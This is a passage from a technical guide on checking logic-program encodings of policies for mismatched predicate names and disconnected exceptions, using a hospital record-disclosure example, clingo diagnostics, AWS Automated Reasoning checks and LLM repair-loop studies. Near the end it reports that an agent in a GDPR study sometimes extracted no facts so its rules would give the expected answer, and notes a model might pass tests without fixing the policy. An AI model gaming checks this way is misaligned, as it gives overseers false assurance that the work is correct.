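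In defeasible deontic logic, a bridge to an exception needs its own place in the superiority relation. In the earlier example, `r1` forbids `disclose`, `r2` permits `share`, and the pair `r2 > r1` has no effect. The repair takes two lines:

```
rb: [P] share(R) => [P] disclose(R)
rb > r1
```

As before, the rule without its superiority pair would only block the prohibition.

Bridging rules and merges share a weakness in that they often have no source sentence. The policy may never state that sharing means disclosing. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* tells judges to fail a formula whose conclusion asserts more than its source sentence does, but judges can't apply that test to a bridging rule with no source sentence. It makes sense to keep these rules in a separate file, each with a reason and the name of the person who approved it.

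### Searching for bridges when a proof fails

A large rule set has too many pairs of predicates to consider them all. The 1,170 predicates in the nutrition test form 683,865 pairs. *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by looking for a bridge only when the solver needs one.

One system translates a problem into first-order logic and keeps a table with the type and original wording of each element. It then tries to prove both the question's claim and its negation. In one example, a proof requires `SmarterThanBefore(h)`, where h is Harry, but the premises lead only to `Smarter(h)`. The system proposes a one-way bridge from `Smarter(h)` to `SmarterThanBefore(h)`. A small model ranks such candidates by similarity of meaning, another estimates whether the bridge's condition implies its conclusion, and a language model makes the final decision. The solver must still prove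 the condition, and the system rejects circular support.

This system scored 88.7% on FOLIO, slightly above Claude Opus 5's best result without a solver, 87.8%. It is unclear how much the bridges contributed, because the system falls back on written reasoning if three attempts at a formal proof fail, and the paper gives no score without bridges.

The method would need changes for ASP. In first-order logic, a missing link makes a proof fail, but in ASP, a missing exception lets the solver prove the prohibition, so there is no failed proof to start from. The search would instead have to start from the `not` conditions behind a conclusion. If `forbidden(disclose(rec1))` depends on `not permitted(disclose(rec1))`, the system should check whether any derived atom, such as `allowed(share(rec1))`, might mean the same as the missing permission. A bad bridge can also do more harm in ASP, because it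 can remove a prohibition.

### Solvers that match similar names

Some logic programming systems leave the names unchanged and match them approximately while reasoning. Ordinary Prolog uses unification, which makes two atoms identical by filling in their variables and fails if the predicates differ. Weak unification also matches different symbols if they are similar enough, and scores the match.

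*A Fuzzy Logic Programming Environment for Managing Similarity and Truth Degrees* (2015) describes FASILL, a language in which the scores come from a similarity relation between symbols. A match fails if two symbols have no similarity under that relation. A hospital could review such a relation in advance. *NLProlog* (2019) applies weak unification to questions about natural-language text. In *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods*, Tarau (2025) matches assumed facts against model-generated content in a vector database, which retrieves entries by similarity.

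Approximate matching suits questions where a plausible answer is useful, but it handles exceptions badly. *NLProlog* leaves out negation. Adding it would require deciding whether `not permitted(disclose(rec1))` holds when `allowed(share(rec1))` matches `permitted(disclose(rec1))` with a score of 0.8. The hospital would release the record with a cutoff of 0.75 but not with one of 0.85. Similarity is also normally symmetric, so it can't express that every ambulance is a vehicle without treating vehicles as ambulances to the same degree.

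For the hospital, similarity scores are better used to find predicates that may be related than to decide whether they are. A script can first standardize spelling and word forms, and a program can then shortlist pairs of similar predicates, including pairs with different arities. A model can use the predicates' definitions and source passages to label each pair as synonyms, broader and narrower, opposites, reversed arguments or unrelated. A person who knows the policy should approve every link that affects a permission or prohibition. Synonyms with the same arguments can then share a name, and other related pairs can have a bridging rule or constraint that fits their relation.

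## Checking a finished rule set for disconnected rules

Some mismatches will remain whatever method produced the names, and the solver will run the broken program without reporting an error. Six checks can find many of them. The first four need only the rules and a list of the case facts, so a script can run them after every change. The last two need test cases, which someone has to write from the original policy. None of the checks requires grouping the policy's expressions by meaning, which the Symbol Dispersion Score does require.

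This version of the hospital policy combines faults from earlier sections and adds a rule about visitor badges:

```
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- record(R), not permitted(disclose(R)).  % 1
allowed(share(R)) :- record(R), consented(R), not withdrawn(R).   % 2
withdrawn(P,R) :- revocation_form(P,R).                           % 3
consented(R) :- patient_of(P,R), signed(P,R).                     % 4
consented(R) :- patient_of(P,R), guardian(G,P), signed(G,R).      % 5
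guardian(P,G) :- appointed(G,P).                                  % 6
obliged(disclose(R)) :- record(R), transferred(R).                % 7
permitted(A) :- obliged(A).                                       % 8
forbidden(share(R)) :- record(R), sealed(R).                      % 9
:- obliged(A), forbidden(A).                                      % 10
needs_badge(V) :- visitor(V).                                     % 11
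```

Here `signed(S,R)` means that S signed the consent form for record R, and `appointed(G,P)` means that a court appointed G as P's guardian. Rule 8 makes every obligatory act a permitted one. The case facts use eight predicates: `record`, `patient_of`, `signed`, `revocation_form`, `appointed`, `transferred`, `sealed` and `visitor`. Four rules have the wrong conclusion:

| Rule | Conclusion as written | Correct conclusion |
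|---|---|---|
| 2 | `allowed(share(R))` | `permitted(disclose(R))` |
| 3 | `withdrawn(P,R)` | `withdrawn(R)` |
| 6 | `guardian(P,G)` | `guardian(G,P)` |
| 9 | `forbidden(share(R))` | `forbidden(disclose(R))` |

### Conditions that nothing can satisfy

The first check lists every predicate that appears in a condition but is neither derived by a rule nor supplied by a case fact. In this program, it lists only the one-argument `withdrawn` in rule 2, because rule 3 derives `withdrawn` with two arguments.

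clingo does part of this work itself. When a condition contains an atom that no rule or fact defines, it prints "info: atom is undefined", followed by the atom. As Potassco (2019) explains in its user guide, this often means that someone misspelled a predicate or left out an argument. Some versions print "atom does not occur in any rule head" instead.

clingo can't tell which predicates are case facts, so genuine inputs cause false alarms. Suppose a case contains only `record(rec1)`, `patient_of(ana,rec1)` and `signed(ana,rec1)`. clingo would print a note for `withdrawn`, and also for `revocation_form`, `appointed`, `transferred`, `sealed` and `visitor`, which are merely absent from this case. It also stops after 20 such notes and silently drops the rest. A long policy can easily have more than 20 unused inputs in a given case, so the note that matters may never appear.

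A `#defined` directive removes the false alarms. For example, `#defined sealed/1.` stops clingo from reporting that `sealed` with one argument is undefined. *concretizer*, a change to the ASP program inside the Spack package manager, adds such a line for an input that may be missing. Potassco's *reify-defined.lp* is a file of these lines for one standard set of inputs. For the hospital, a script should generate the lines from the vocabulary list, which marks each predicate as a case fact or the conclusion of a rule. Someone who adds them by hand to silence the notes could easily include `withdrawn/1` and hide the fault.

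The check misses the broken consent exception in rule 2. In the original two-rule example, it would have reported `permitted(disclose(R))` because no rule derived it. Here, rules 7 and 8 derive it for transferred patients, so the check doesn't report the condition in rule 1. If a rule has one working exception, the check misses every broken exception to that rule.

### Unused conclusions and repeated names

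The second check lists conclusions that no condition tests for and that the assistant never looks up. Three conclusions appear in no condition: `allowed(share(R))`, `withdrawn(P,R)` and `needs_badge(V)`. The assistant looks up `needs_badge` when a visitor arrives, so a list of the outputs it uses would remove that one and leave the other two, which are faults.

Comparing the results of the two checks can suggest a repair. The first found one unmet condition, `withdrawn(R)`, and the second found two unused conclusions, so a reviewer has two pairs to consider instead of the 136 formed by the program's 17 predicates. The reviewer would match `withdrawn(R)` with `withdrawn(P,R)` and either correct rule 3 or add a bridging rule. The other unused conclusion, `allowed(share(R))`, doesn't match any unmet condition, so the reviewer has to check the policy to find out what it should affect.

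The second check misses rule 9. Its conclusion looks used because rule 10 tests for `forbidden(A)`, where A can be any act.

The third check lists names that occur with more than one arity, here only `withdrawn`. It should cover act names too. Otherwise, when the hospital adds a recipient to `disclose(R)`, making it `disclose(R,T)`, the check would miss a rule that still has the old form.

Some repeated names are deliberate. Spack's program has `variant_set` with two arguments and with three, and a rule derives the shorter form from the longer one. The script can skip any name that has a bridging rule like this. The check can't find a mismatch between two different names, such as `withdrawn` and `revoked`.

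### The rule graph

For the fourth check, a script draws a graph with a point for each rule and a line between any two rules that share a predicate. It ignores the case facts, since `record` alone would otherwise connect rules 1, 2, 7 and 9. The hospital program falls into four components:

- rules 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10, on disclosure, transfers and sealed records
- rules 2, 4, 5 and 6, on consent and guardians
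- rule 3, on revocation
- rule 11, on visitor badges

The theorem on programs that share no predicates implies that a rule in one component can't act as an exception to a rule in another. The graph therefore proves that consent has no effect on the prohibition and that revocation has no effect on consent. It can't show whether this isolation is a fault. Rule 11 is as isolated as rule 3, but it should be, because badges have nothing to do with disclosure.

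Someone who knows the policy has to look at each component and decide whether it should be separate. Cross-references in the policy can speed this up. If the consent passage begins "Section 2 does not apply where", its rules belong in the same component as the rules from Section 2. A script can test for this if each rule is labeled with the passage it came from.

Two rules can also share a component without being properly connected. Rule 9 is in the first component because it uses `forbidden`, although it bans `share` and the others concern `disclose`. A finer graph isolates rule 9 by treating `forbidden(share)` and `forbidden(disclose)` as different predicates and leaving out constraints such as rule 10.

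No version of the graph finds the swapped arguments in rule 6, and neither do the first three checks.

Another easy check in defeasible deontic logic is to have a script report every pair of rules in the superiority relation whose conclusions are not complementary. It would report `r2 > r1` in the earlier example, where one rule forbids `disclose` and the other permits `share`. False alarms should be rare, because people normally write a superiority pair only when they think the two rules conflict.

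### Paired scenarios

The fifth check runs the rules on pairs of cases. For each exception in the policy, someone writes two cases that differ only in whether the exception applies, and the verdict has to change between them. In the table, the verdict is whether the answer set forbids disclosing the record. Each case includes the facts that Ana is the patient in `rec1` and her son Leo is the patient in `rec2`.

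| Exception | Other facts in both cases | Fact added in the second case | Expected verdict | Broken program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's consent | None | `signed(ana,rec1)` | Forbidden, then not forbidden | Forbidden both times |
| Revocation | `signed(ana,rec1)` | `revocation_form(ana,rec1)` | Not forbidden, then forbidden | Forbidden both times |
| Guardian's consent | `appointed(ana,leo)` | `signed(ana,rec2)` | Forbidden, then not forbidden | Forbidden both times |
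| Transfer | None | `transferred(rec1)` | Forbidden, then not forbidden | As expected |

The revocation row shows why two cases are needed. A single test in which Ana revokes her consent would pass, but only because the broken program never registered her consent and so forbids disclosure anyway. If someone then corrected only rule 2, the program would release her record even after the revocation. The whole set of pairs therefore has to be rerun after every repair.

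The guardian pair is the first check to find the swapped arguments. It should be accompanied by a pair in which Leo signs the form for his mother's record and the verdict must stay the same. Once rule 2 is correct, rule 6 would let Leo's signature lift the prohibition, and only this kind of pair would reveal that error.

The first case of each pair must not trigger any other exception. If Ana had also transferred to another hospital, her signature would not change the result even in a correct program.

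Tests written as facts, like those in the table, skip the model that extracts facts from a request. If that model writes `consent_given(rec1)`, every pair can pass while the assistant still fails, so some pairs should start from a plain English description.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of this kind of failure. An invented company wants to change its consent screen by ticking the advertising box in advance, and the question is whether the new screen would be legal. The facts that the system extracted mostly described the old screen, including that consent was not the default. Running the system on a description of each screen and comparing the results would probably have exposed the problem, since it would have extracted much the same facts from both.

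One pair per exception is manageable even for a long policy. But an exception that nobody noticed in the text has no pair, and testing exceptions one at a time can miss faults that appear only when several apply at once.

### Cases that trigger two conflicting rules

The sixth check looks for conflicts that the program should report but doesn't. For each pair of rules that people know to conflict, someone builds a case that triggers both. The duty to send a transferred patient's record conflicts with a court's seal, so the case has the facts `record(rec1)`, `transferred(rec1)` and `sealed(rec1)`. The correct program has no answer set for it. The broken one returns:

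```
record(rec1)  transferred(rec1)  sealed(rec1)
obliged(disclose(rec1))  permitted(disclose(rec1))  forbidden(share(rec1))
```

An ordinary-looking answer set indicates failure here. Once the hospital decides whether the transfer or the court prevails, someone should change the rules and make that decision the expected result.

When the test does work, "no answer set" is an unhelpful message, since it doesn't identify the rules at fault. During testing, a rule can replace the constraint:

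```
conflict(A) :- obliged(A), forbidden(A).
```

With correct names, the answer set then contains `conflict(disclose(rec1))`, which at least identifies the act.

Building the cases can also expose a missing constraint. Suppose Ana consents to the release of a sealed record. With all the names corrected, the program concludes both `permitted(disclose(rec1))` and `forbidden(disclose(rec1))`, and rule 10 doesn't flag the conflict because it covers only obligations. The policy needs either a second constraint or a rule that determines which conclusion holds.

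The check covers only conflicts that somebody already suspects. Testing every pair is impractical for a large rule set. The 427 rules that Datla and colleagues extracted would form 90,951 pairs, and most would combine rules about unrelated things.

### Amazon's quality report

Amazon Bedrock, a commercial cloud service, includes something close to the graph check. Its Automated Reasoning checks turn a company's document into a policy made of rules and variables, then use the policy to validate a chatbot's answers. A variable such as `tenureMonths` works like a predicate but takes no arguments, so errors in arity and argument order can't occur.

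The service produces a quality report each time it builds or changes a policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* explains the main entries. The report lists variables that no rule refers to (unused variables), groups of rules that have no variables in common (disjoint rule sets), and rules that contradict each other.

AWS advises customers to check why rule sets are disjoint. If one set covers leave and another covers expenses, there is nothing to fix. If both concern employee benefits but use different variables for the same concept, the customer should merge the variables. AWS's technical reference page, *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDisjointRuleSet*, gives only one explanation, that the rules address different concerns, so a developer who reads only that page could overlook duplicate variables.

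AWS defines two rules as connected if they share any variable, even one that only holds a fact about the user. A report using this definition would miss the broken consent exception in the hospital program, because rules 1 and 2 both mention `record`. The list of unused variables would not reveal it either, because `allowed(share(R))` appears in a rule.

A mismatch can also hide a contradiction, as in the transfer example. AWS describes two conflicting rules about leave, which the report can flag because both use `eligibleForLeave`. If one had used `canTakeLeave`, the report would not show the conflict.

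AWS has another way to find duplicate names, which works even when the rules are connected. Several models translate each question, and the service reports an ambiguous translation if they disagree. For example, one model may translate "2 years of service" as `tenureMonths = 24` and another as `monthsOfService = 24`. This tests for synonyms using the users' own words, but it fails if all the models choose the same wrong variable.

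AWS recommends keeping one variable, expanding its description to cover phrases like "length of service" and "seniority", deleting the other and updating the rules. It also recommends deleting unused variables, because they can compete with active ones during translation. Lowering the level of agreement the service requires would also reduce ambiguity reports, but AWS treats this as a last resort because it would let more wrong translations through.

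AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting with a single section of a document, reviewing and testing the resulting rules, and fixing any problems before merging further sections one at a time, so that the customer can see which section introduced a problem. This is especially useful for naming problems. If a new component or an unused conclusion appears after a merge, the reviewer only has to compare the new section's names with the existing ones. Merging sections one at a time is slower than working in parallel, as is reusing names during translation.

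This service has no priorities between rules, so AWS tells customers to write each exception into the general rule, as in "full-time, more than 12 months' service and not on probation". Suppose an employee is on probation but that fact is recorded under another name. ASP would treat the missing fact as false, so the employee would get the leave, whereas AWS's logic treats the missing value as unknown, and the service reports that the answer holds only under some conditions. A name mismatch in this service is therefore more likely to produce an unexpected conditional answer than a confident mistake.

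### Letting a model repair the program

A model can also try to find and fix the faults itself. In Ishay and Lee's repair loop, the model revises its program up to ten times based on clingo's output. Average accuracy over six benchmarks and five models was 78.0% with the loop, 54.6% with the first programs alone, and 51.3% for the models without a solver.

These gains are weak evidence about naming, because the model sees the whole problem at once and the study doesn't count naming errors separately. The average also obscures a weaker result on BoardgameQA, the benchmark most like a policy with exceptions. Its rules conflict, and the text specifies which one prevails. The loop scored 82.4% there, slightly below the 84.7% the models scored on their own. Ishay and Lee suggest that the stated priorities make these problems easy to solve without a solver, and that the models may have seen the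 benchmark in training.

In the paper's worked example, the loop corrected a program for a puzzle where each house has one occupant with one job. The first program made the person in house 1 both an architect and a lawyer, and the model rewrote it with the missing rules. The loop is good at catching errors like this because an answer set that breaks the puzzle's own terms is easy to recognize as wrong. A disconnected exception is harder to recognize because it produces something like `forbidden(disclose(rec1))`, which is a normal verdict for a medical record.

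Clingo's note about an undefined atom would be the best clue to a disconnected rule, but it goes to the error stream, and the loop's prompt lets the model ignore that stream if it considers the answer correct.

Revision can also lower accuracy. On questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one answer set, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 55.3% when it could revise its programs. Across all the benchmarks, 37% of the results it accepted were wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was the weakest of the five models and the only one not trained for long reasoning, so current models would probably do better.

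A failed pair of scenarios would give a model much more information, because it identifies an exception that had no effect. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a test-driven loop in which a tool works out what to change so that a policy passes the customer's tests. The announcement gives no success rate.

The model might satisfy the tests without fixing the policy. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in their GDPR system, where the agent that extracts facts sometimes extracted none so that the rules would produce the expected "false". The hospital should therefore withhold some pairs from the model and run them only on the finished program.

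### What human reviewers found

In the same GDPR study, one language-model agent wrote a scenario with a yes-or-no question, a set of rules with exceptions, and the facts of the case. Four other agents scored the scenario, the format, the logic and the law from 0 to 100. The 400 samples with an average score above 70 went on to human review. Six annotators picked 120 clear cases from these and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert then reviewed them.

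Many of the bad samples had rules that ran correctly and were consistent with each other but misstated the law. In one scenario, a manufacturer hires an outside health provider to examine its machine operators, and the GDPR lets the provider process their medical data. The law treats the two organizations separately, but the generated rules applied the exception to the whole program, so they also allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to use employees' anxiety scores and medication records. The first four checks would miss this error, and a pair of scenarios would reveal it only if someone thought to vary which organization uses the data.

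Reviewers also found redundant names. One sample used three names for the absence of any exception under Article 9. It derived `no_a9_exception_applies` from `no_a9_grounds_true`, which it derived from `not_any_a9_ground_true`. This did not harm the verdict because rules connected the three names, but in a larger rule set, a model formalizing later passages would have three names to choose from.

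Nguyen and colleagues conclude that automated verification can't reliably detect misstated exceptions without people. Their design may make automated verification look worse than it is. Because the system averaged the four scores, a sample with 95 for scenario, format and logic would pass even with a legal score of zero. The study also can't show how reliable the human reviewers were, since no two of them judged the same sample. And each sample had its own rules and facts, so nobody checked whether predicate names matched across articles.

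The study is still a good reason to involve a lawyer, and the last two checks are a practical way to do so. A hospital lawyer may not be able to read ASP, but can say whether Ana's signature should release Leo's record, or whether a court's seal outweighs a transfer. Those answers become the expected verdicts for the tests.
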